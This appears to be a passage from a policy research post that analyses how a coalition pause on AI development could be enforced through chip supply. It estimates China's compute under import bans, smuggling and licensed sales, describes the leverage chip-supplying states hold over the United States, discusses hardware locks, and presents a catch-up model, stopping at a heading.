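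The coalition would almost certainly ban chip sales to China, a legal barrier that American buyers would not face. Chinese demand for advanced chips is large. Companies applied for licences to export 3.4 million of them to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Munich Eye's *US approved nearly 900,000 AI chip exports to China over six months*. Buyers who expect a refusal may ask for more than they need, so the 2.5 million chips not approved probably overstate how many more China would have bought.

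Smuggling would become more tempting once the coalition's own companies had no use for new chips and sellers had to cut prices. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, even though American companies were competing for the same products. A small leak could have a large effect because the world's compute grows so quickly. At the recent rate, a year's new chips add about one and a half times the compute that already exists. If the factories kept running and a tenth of that output reached China, China would gain compute equal to 15 percent of the existing world total, on top of the 10 percent it already had.

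Working locks would stop most smuggled chips from running during a pause. Under Buterin's rule, every chip would need the same three signatures, so one smuggled to Shenzhen would halt along with those in Virginia. The main risk would be unlocked chips, including those already in the coalition's data centers, which owners might secretly sell once they could no longer run them. The coalition could reduce this risk by ending production of unlocked chips before the pause and keeping a count of the existing ones at monitored sites.

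Beijing currently limits imports for its own reasons. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 performs about as many operations as an H100, so this stockpile equals roughly 30 percent of the compute China had at the end of 2025. If the coalition paused and Beijing decided it wanted the chips, they would already be on Chinese territory.

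## Whether China could supply itself with chips

If a coalition cut off China's imports, China's compute could grow only as fast as its own factories allowed, and they are far behind. Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together, those chips will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year.

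That comparison is more relevant to a race than to a pause, because the danger during a pause would depend on how much compute China already had and how much it could add.

### How China makes an AI chip

An AI chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory that feeds them data. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now makes most of Huawei's dies. Export controls keep SMIC from buying ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes on older deep-ultraviolet machines, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI finds that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain about that far behind until 2030.

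SMIC's defects also limit die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors worked, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. Huawei seems to have moved to smaller dies for this reason. Its main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At that defect rate, the change would roughly double the share of working dies, from 18 to 35 percent. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, gets only about one usable die in five, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

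Huawei increasingly depends for memory on CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers. To turn DRAM into HBM, a manufacturer thins the dies, stacks eight or more of them, and connects the layers with vertical wires. CXMT makes plenty of ordinary DRAM but struggles with the stacks. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that about 35 percent of its HBM dies work and 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, so about a quarter of the dies end up in usable HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier.

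China is stronger at packaging, the work of joining dies and memory into one unit. Chinese companies have done this for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import many of the machines they need. Huawei relies heavily on packaging. It plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, but SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only 20 percent. Most of the improvement must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, but not in its AI chips until 2030.

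The last obstacle is software. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so developers get less of a chip's rated performance. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The Chinese delivery company Meituan has since said that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If it is true, software may slow Chinese developers down but no longer stops them from training large models. Losing access to Nvidia would also give China a strong reason to improve its software.

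### Why memory is the first limit

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips combines several sources of memory, some of which would disappear without imports.

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

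Huawei's chips together equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Even using the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's output.

The foreign HBM comes largely from a stockpile of 13 million stacks that Chinese companies built before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and their enforcement. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

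Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The figure is uncertain, but Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's anywhere in Epoch AI's ranges.

Epoch AI attributes this gap to memory supply and chip performance. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these make Nvidia's output nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. By 2028, growing Chinese production should reduce Nvidia's lead in memory to 11 times, but better Nvidia chips will raise its lead in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times. Huawei's weak chips will then hold it back nearly as much as its lack of memory, and Nvidia's output will still be about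 100 times as large.

For a pause, the growth in China's memory supply matters more than Huawei's size relative to Nvidia. The Ascend 950 performs about half as well as an H100, so the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM equal roughly 120,000 H100s. Reaching the equivalent of 1 million H100s by 2028 would be about an eightfold increase in two years. China would be adding a substantial amount of compute, even though Huawei would still look negligible beside Nvidia.

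The estimate of 1 million also leaves out chips with ordinary memory, such as Huawei's Ascend 950PR. At half an H100 each, the 750,000 950PRs equal about 380,000 H100s, three times the computing power Huawei gets from chips with Chinese HBM this year. Their memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so they suit only some AI work. Huawei designed them to process the user's prompt, which requires less data movement than generating the answer. Huawei's published plans don't rely on ordinary memory for later chips, but the company could return to it if an embargo left no better choice.

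### Why some forecasts are higher

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts many dies.) They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. Each 910C is equivalent to about three-quarters of an H100, so these would add nearly 4 million H100-equivalents a year.

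China's ambitions are higher still. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that China wants to raise its output of advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. Some of Nikkei's sources said Beijing wanted to add another 500,000 by 2030. SemiAnalysis thought China already had more than twice Nikkei's starting figure, perhaps because the two count different processes as advanced.

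That disagreement has little effect on the forecast for finished chips, because both figures are for processor wafers and the shortage is in memory. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's 240,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, however, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis.

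Those figures are 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. An error in them would change the results considerably. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites a Korean report that CXMT is converting about 20 percent of its DRAM output to HBM. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* gives a forecast of 350,000 wafers a month for the company's total output by the end of 2026. Together, these would put HBM at about 70,000 wafers a month, more than double SemiAnalysis's figure of 30,000 for that date.

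Recent news makes the higher number hard to believe for 2026. CXMT had aimed to launch its HBM3 in the first half of the year but had not ordered mass production, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Downing's report from late November also points to a slow start.

Chinese state media emphasise progress elsewhere. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that CXMT has begun mass-producing its fifth generation of DRAM, and that Huawei has brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. A second version will follow in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Better chips would provide more computing power per gigabyte of memory, but Huawei would still need the memory.

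The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes much higher production, with Huawei making 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still estimates that they would have only 4 percent and then 2 percent of Nvidia's computing power. This supports the argument that China would lose a race in chip production. It is less reassuring about a pause, because 4 million chips with half the performance of an H100 would add 2 million H100-equivalents in one year, about as much compute as China had at the end of 2025.

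### What China gets from abroad

Smugglers have brought China about a third of its compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that appear in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its middle assumption, that about a quarter of this trade comes to light, gives a total of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sells, which gives 700,000. Combining the two gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025.

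The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses about sales that have no public record. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 452,000. Its estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of equipment.

Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may become more important than smuggled chips. Wang and colleagues report that some Chinese companies still obtain HBM3 through offices or partners in third countries, and that others import partly assembled products, remove the HBM and attach it to Chinese processors. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output that year would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million.

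Epoch AI thinks that amount is implausibly large, since it would cost more than $40 billion at a conservative price. But a pause would make memory easier to smuggle, as it would with chips. Wang and colleagues think memory makers have little reason to risk breaking export controls while legal customers want everything they can produce, and a pause would take those customers away. The coalition would have to guard its memory as carefully as its finished chips, or make much less of it.

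Licensed sales could supply far more chips than smuggling, but so far they have supplied few. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China if the chips passed through the United States, where the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The H200 dates from 2024 but remains useful. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found in December 2025 that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful documented clusters mainly used chips from the same generation.

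Both governments then held up the trade. In July 2026, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing began approving imports case by case in August. Each company was allowed up to about 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

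On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips after selling $2.4 billion worth, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At around $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s. This figure is hard to reconcile with the Reuters report of 600,000 in storage in Hong Kong, which may be much too high.

Nvidia stopped selling H200 chips to China despite having American approval, so sales could resume. But *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company has left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast. Its announcement also came a day after the Commerce Department's new rules, which cover chips rented abroad as well. American rules already banned selling Nvidia's best chips and most HBM to China. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026)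 describes the H200 arrangement as a loophole in these controls.

The new restriction on renting could matter more than the end of H200 sales. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million), mostly in Southeast Asia. That was more than a third of the estimated 2.8 million they could use in total. If a host country such as Malaysia stayed out of the coalition, Chinese companies might keep using the chips there during a pause, including a large cluster that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents from Oracle.

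### China's stock after two years

Suppose the pause begins in January 2027. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents on its territory at the end of 2025. A rough check is the official Chinese figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the country's AI compute, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones.

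During 2026, Huawei adds 0.9 million. If other Chinese designers add 0.3 million, smugglers bring in 0.5 million as they did in 2025, and licensed H200s add 0.1 million, China starts the pause with 3.8 million.

In Epoch AI's model, Huawei makes around 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, and 0.4 million is a reasonable guess for 2027. In the same model, other Chinese designers get roughly 30 percent of the country's HBM. If they use it as efficiently as Huawei, the national total for the two years is about 2 million. Chips with ordinary memory add another 0.8 million if Huawei keeps making them at its 2026 rate.

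The table compares three cases, in millions of H100-equivalents. The middle column assumes smuggling continues at its 2025 rate. In the last column, China also buys H200s for two years at the rate the US government approved them between December 2025 and May 2026.

| | No imports | Smuggling | Smuggling and licensed sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| New chips with Chinese HBM | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
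| New chips with ordinary memory | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Smuggled chips | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Licensed H200s | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Stock after two years | 6.6 | 7.6 | 11.1 |

Without imports, China's compute would grow by about three-quarters in two years. If it started with 10 percent of the world's total, it would end with about 17 percent of the pre-pause total. If a coalition had switched off all other compute, its cut would shrink from 90 percent to 83 percent, compared with 74 percent if China kept adding chips at a steady pace and 37 percent if its additions kept accelerating. Continued smuggling would reduce the 83 percent cut to 80 percent, and licensed sales on top of that would reduce it to 71 percent.

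The starting stock is enough to keep Chinese developers working at large scale. A training run like the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, uses roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents. Developers rarely disclose these figures for their latest models, but if training runs have since grown as fast as the world's compute, a leading model in late 2026 would need about 500,000. China's 3.8 million could in theory support seven such runs at once on the first day of the pause, and thirteen after two years without imports. In practice, the country would also need chips for smaller experiments and for running finished models.

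Most of these chips are also scattered across different sites. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that many companies share China's domestic supply and that domestic chips tend to have more defects. Nvidia doesn't service large clusters of smuggled chips. Beijing could order companies to pool their hardware, but engineers would still have to move the chips or connect sites over long distances.

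Huawei's data center at Horinger gives an idea of how long it takes to gather Chinese chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracked its construction with satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building opened in June 2025. By August 2026, three buildings held about 81,000 H100-equivalents and could draw 170 megawatts. A training run that took three months on 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about 18 months there.

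Epoch AI expects another building to raise the total to 104,000 by the end of December, and one more to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. Buildings at the site take about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. If China began a new site at the start of a two-year pause and built at that speed, the site would open as the pause ended. Using existing data centers with spare power would be faster, so a government preparing for exclusion would want to expand them beforehand.

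### How long the limit would last

An import ban would therefore slow the growth of China's compute but leave it enough for frontier training. Growth seems fairly likely to stay slow through 2028, because new memory factories and stacking lines take time to build, and Chinese manufacturers would need to do much better than SemiAnalysis expects to change the total greatly.

Beijing could speed this up by ordering CXMT to make more HBM. The company currently has good commercial reasons to favor ordinary DRAM, which has higher margins and gives more than three times as many bits per wafer, and the prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. But state investors together own more than 30 percent of CXMT and might overrule its managers in an emergency such as China's exclusion from a pause. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for 500,000 wafers a month by the end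 of 2028, with a fifth going to HBM. If half went to HBM and yields held up, HBM output would be two and a half times what they forecast.

The coalition could respond by cutting off chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Patel and colleagues found that CXMT could still buy the best machines for making HBM's vertical connections from Japanese suppliers, and that some SMIC factories could buy older ASML machines capable of printing AI processors. Forecasts of Chinese output assume that much of this trade continues. A coalition that included Japan and the Netherlands could stop these sales and withhold spare parts and maintenance. Chinese companies have stockpiled years' worth of equipment, so an equipment ban would probably limit production more in 2029 and 2030 than in the first year of a pause.

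By 2030, a chip embargo would no longer be reliable if China could still buy chipmaking machines. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for that year, China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and devotes 30 percent of them to HBM, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That single year's output would be about two to three times China's entire stock in the example above, though only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch AI warns that the calculation is rough, and it depends on China greatly expanding its memory production.

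The hardware locks that a chip-authorization scheme relies on are unlikely to be widespread before about 2032 to 2034. By then, China might be making large numbers of chips without locks, in which case withholding foreign chips would achieve much less. An import ban would help most in the next two or three years, before the locks are ready.

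## Whether chip-supplying states could bind the United States

The United States would back an embargo on China, but chip-supplying states would have to overcome American power to impose one on the United States. They would still start with a large advantage, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips but make few of them at home. Those companies rely on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which in turn rely on machines and materials from the Netherlands and Japan.

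If those four governments stopped deliveries together, they could probably keep American compute close to its existing level for about two years, but they could not switch any of it off.

### Who controls each link

TSMC fabricates about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). It also does most of the advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) take 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. They also bought nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. Yet they used only about 11 percent of leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones, PCs and networking equipment need the same wafers. Taiwan could therefore refuse to make American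 AI chips and keep most of TSMC's other business, at least until Washington retaliated.

SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron is American, but its HBM has come mainly from factories in Taiwan and Japan, whose governments could block exports.

American companies control other links in the chip supply chain. Synopsys and Cadence sell much of the software that engineers use to design advanced chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that every leading chip factory needs, and ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines use a light source that the company builds in San Diego. *AI Supply Chains*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, concludes that no region has a complete supply chain and that this is partly stabilizing, since no country can dominate the whole chain.

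| Link | Who controls it | How soon a cut would hurt American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor dies | TSMC, about 90% | Within months |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Within months |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly all | Within months |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | Years, or sooner if ASML stopped servicing machines |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for printing chips | Mostly Japanese companies | When American factories ran out of stock |
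| Design software and many factory machines | Mostly American companies | Not at all; Washington could withhold these from the suppliers |

### Stopping growth but not the installed chips

An embargo would stop the deliveries that American data centers use to add chips and replace failed ones, but the data centers would keep the chips they already have.

Cutting off chip deliveries would make a large difference to American compute. If the coalition switched off its own chips but kept supplying American companies, American compute would grow in two years from 72 percent of the pre-pause world total to between 190 and 450 percent. With no deliveries and no domestic production, it would stay at or below 72 percent. If 10 percent of chips failed each year, it would drop to 58 percent after two years.

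The world's compute would then be 42 percent lower than before the pause, less than half the cut that Buterin wanted. At the same failure rate, American compute would take almost 19 years to fall to 10 percent of the old total. Owners can also keep using old hardware. CNAS reports that Meta plans to use some older data centers for longer because it cannot get new servers fast enough.

Developers would meanwhile get more out of the chips they had. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued, a fixed stock of chips could do nine times as much after two years. The US government could also move chips from advertising and search to AI research. But counting H100-equivalents understates what an embargo would deny American companies, because newer chips also have better memory and connections. Epoch AI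 finds that these improvements helped the world's capacity to run AI agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The coalition would need to act with little warning. At recent growth rates, American companies add about a fifth to their stock of chips every quarter, and they would buy everything they could if they saw an embargo coming. Chinese companies did this with Samsung's memory chips in late 2024. A public treaty that took effect only after enough states joined would give American buyers months or years to prepare.

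### How soon American factories could fill the gap

TSMC's first factory in Arizona already makes 4-nanometre chips, and the company plans five more as part of a $165 billion investment. Because AI chips need relatively few wafers, even one factory could matter. If it processed 20,000 wafers a month, made only AI chips, and got 45 working dies from each wafer, it would produce nearly 11 million dies a year. That is enough for 5.4 million of Nvidia's two-die Blackwell chips, or roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's entire 2026 output. These assumptions are generous, since other customers now use much of the factory, but the US government could give AI chips priority in an emergency.

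The dies would be useless without packaging and memory. Amkor, an American packaging company, has planned to start production in Arizona in early 2028. SK Hynix plans a plant in Indiana, but a Korean embargo would presumably cover that plant's memory dies. Micron is building memory factories in the United States, but CNAS says new advanced factories take two to four years, and sometimes longer. Some American designers, including Cerebras and Groq, make AI chips that need no HBM, so a few companies could expand sooner.

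If the embargo began in January 2027, American production would therefore probably stay very low through 2028 and recover substantially between 2029 and 2031. President Trump is more optimistic and expects the United States to have half of the world's chipmaking by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* doubts that Taiwanese investment can make much difference that quickly, given shortages of labour and water. An industry forecast in Taipei Times (2025) puts the United States' share of capacity for chips below 10 nanometres at almost 30 percent by 2032.

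Even these dates assume that foreign equipment and materials keep arriving. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Taiwanese suppliers explain why they would rather export to American factories than move there: "come back when there is a third fab". If the Netherlands and Japan joined the embargo, new American factories would have no extreme-ultraviolet machines, and existing factories would run short of chemicals. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic but says reserves and alternative suppliers could greatly reduce US vulnerability to China.

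### What Washington could do in return

The most direct tool the United States has is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or machines. In 2020 the United States used the rule to make TSMC stop supplying Huawei. Since 2022 it has also barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because the company depends on equipment from the United States and its allies.

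The rule can only block sales, so to make TSMC resume deliveries, Washington would have to threaten to withhold machines, spare parts and software. According to the consultancy Deloitte, chipmakers without access to American design tools might have to revert to older, less efficient processes.

But a crippled TSMC would make fewer chips for everyone, including Nvidia, Apple and American carmakers. A coalition that wanted a pause could accept losing the AI chips, so the pressure on it would come from losing the other leading-edge wafers, roughly 89 percent of the total, which go mostly to other products. The United States would suffer too. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that losing Taiwan's supply chain could cost the country $1.6 trillion, 何 reports.

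Tariffs on chips would be an even weaker threat, because they don't affect a supplier that has already stopped selling. They are also expensive for the country that imposes them. A January 2026 proclamation introduced a 25 percent chip tariff and allowed for a second phase. CCIA, a technology trade association, estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that extending such tariffs to data centers would cost the United States about $180 billion a year. Tariffs on Korean and Japanese cars would be a more useful threat.

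For Taiwan and South Korea, the hardest threat to resist would be the loss of American protection. Taiwan relies on American weapons and on the possibility that American forces would help if China attacked. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and relies on the American nuclear deterrent against North Korea. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would devastate the island's economy and reduce first-year GDP by 23 percent in South Korea, 14.7 percent in Japan and 6.6 percent in the United States (Insurance Journal, 2026).

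Taiwan's chip industry is one reason for Washington to protect the island. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that a Dutch lithography machine may do more to deter the next war there than aircraft carriers. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that competition over AI has made Taiwan more important to the United States. If Taiwan stopped supplying AI chips, it would lose some of its importance to the United States when it most needed American help. A Taiwanese government would accept that risk only if it considered uncontrolled AI about as dangerous as a Chinese invasion.

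The Netherlands is safer, but it also depends on NATO, and American companies run much of the cloud computing that European governments and businesses use. Washington could order those companies to restrict service, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos model in June 2026. European governments would have trouble replacing email, storage and payment systems quickly, even if they no longer wanted American AI.

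### Epoch AI's supply-shock model

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through the economy using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. It then modelled the effects of a disruption to Taiwan's supply and of decoupling, in which trade links between economies break.

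Input-output tables capture indirect purchases that direct trade figures miss. If chips make up 20 percent of the cost of a circuit board, and circuit boards make up 10 percent of the cost of a car, then chips account for 2 percent of the car's cost through that route, even if the carmaker never buys a chip directly. The standard calculation repeats this step to count every indirect purchase. If *A* is the table of inputs needed per dollar of output and *d* is what final customers buy, total production is *d* + *Ad* + *A*²*d* + …, which equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*, where *I* is the identity matrix. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses input-output tables that separate semiconductors from the rest of the electronics industry.

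The 2.7 ratio covers whole economies, so it is weak evidence of whether an embargo on AI chips could slow American developers. China's large electronics industry puts chips into phones, appliances and machinery, so a general shortage would stop much of Chinese production. American AI companies could depend on Taiwan far more than the average American business does, and the ratio would barely reflect it.

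If the dispute spread and American retaliation shut down Taiwan's factories, China would probably suffer more than the United States, so Beijing would have reason to hesitate before encouraging Taiwan to start an embargo. China also suffers more in Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, losing 11 percent of GDP, about 1.7 times the American loss, although those losses come from much more than missing chips.

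China is less vulnerable further up the supply chain. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* finds that the United States generally depends more on its suppliers for processed materials than China does. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that American chipmakers buy more than 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips. A coalition that included China could therefore hold back the American factories meant to replace Taiwan's. RIETI notes that China has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, but that the restrictions had not directly reduced chip production.

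### Whether the suppliers would act together

The suppliers would not all have to agree, because Taiwan alone could cut off the supply of most new American AI chips for a year or two, and South Korea alone could cut off most of the memory those chips use. But a country that acted alone would face all of the American retaliation, and Taiwan and South Korea, which could hurt American AI fastest, are also the suppliers that most need American protection.

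Chip-supplying states would also give up an export boom. Taiwan's exports rose 44.2 percent to $574.3 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and data-processing machines made up a third of that, or about $190 billion (Chatterjee 2026, *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*). TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have become Asia's three most valuable companies that are not state-owned. If South Korea stopped selling memory while Japan and Taiwan let Micron keep selling it, Micron could charge almost any price. The Institute for Progress reports that some customers are already offering double the regular price for scarce chip inputs.

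The suppliers have little practice at working together without Washington. Maremonti's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* finds that European equipment and Taiwanese manufacturing are complementary, but that the two sides have largely overlooked joint planning for disruptions. The United States also needs these suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that only a coalition can match China's industrial scale, so breaking with its allies would weaken the American position against China. This gives the suppliers bargaining power over smaller demands, such as access to American AI, but it is unlikely to be enough for a total embargo, which today's governments show no sign of considering.

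The suppliers could more easily limit their own expansion. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and CNAS partly blames the current shortage on chipmakers' cautious investment in 2023 and 2024. Governments could prolong the shortage by refusing permits or electricity for new factories. If this held chip deliveries to the United States at their current level, American compute after two years would be less than half what it would be if deliveries kept growing. This would fall short of a pause, but it would avoid an open confrontation, and Washington would find it harder to punish a refused building permit than an embargo.

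### Adding locks at the factory

The coalition could also keep selling AI chips but require them to have locks. TSMC could not easily add the locks by itself, because American designers provide the chip layouts and write the firmware. Taiwan could refuse to make any AI chip without a lock, but Washington could forbid Nvidia to design chips with locks.

The suppliers do control some parts of the finished product. The bottom layer of an HBM stack is a small logic chip that the memory maker helps to design. In principle, this chip could block data unless it received a valid signature, though nobody has built such a lock. Taiwanese companies also assemble most AI servers and could add a security chip to the circuit board, but an owner with physical access could probably bypass it. A hidden lock would backfire if Nvidia's engineers found it, because customers would then have reason to distrust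 everything the factory made.

An open requirement for locks would leave the United States to choose between locked chips and no new chips. If Washington banned locked chips, it would be partly imposing an embargo on itself. If it allowed them and deliveries continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, locked chips would make up about 84 percent of American compute after two years. The coalition could then switch them off, leaving American companies with only the unlocked chips they had at the start, as an embargo would have done. But the companies would have had two years of much faster AI development first, and Washington could have used the time to build factories for unlocked chips in Arizona.

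## How long a pausing side would stay ahead of a holdout

A pausing side needs to know how soon a holdout would overtake it, as well as how many chips the holdout has. The simplest guess is that a six-month lead would last six months, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues estimated for an American pause. The lead would last longer if the holdout gets much of its progress by learning from the leader, because a leader that pauses produces nothing new to learn from.

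Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to work out how much this affects catch-up time, which is how long a trailing country needs to reach the capability at which the leader stopped.

### Gan's equation

Gan measures AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's capability grows according to this equation:

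d*B*/d*t* = *a* · e^(*γt*) · *φ*(*B*)/*φ*(0) + *δ* · max(*F* − *B*, 0)

Here *B* is the follower's capability, *F* is the leader's, and *t* is time in months. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *a* and accelerates at a monthly rate *γ* as the follower adds compute. The term also rises with *φ*, the productivity of research, because better AI systems help build their successors.

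The second term is diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month. If the follower pulls ahead, it has nothing left to learn from the other side and the term becomes zero.

In the baseline, the follower starts six months behind, at −0.058 on the scale. Its own research adds about 0.0014 a month. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, which at first adds about 0.0062, or 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower closes about 60 percent of the gap in the first six months. Its progress then slows because it has much less left to copy, and closing the rest takes another six months, so the six-month lead lasts 12 months.

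In a simpler version, the follower's own research stays at a constant speed, and catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. Dividing this by the original lead gives (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. For a follower that learns almost nothing from the leader, the result is close to 1, so a six-month lead lasts about six months. If diffusion provides four-fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and the same lead lasts about a year.

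### The twelve months is an assumption

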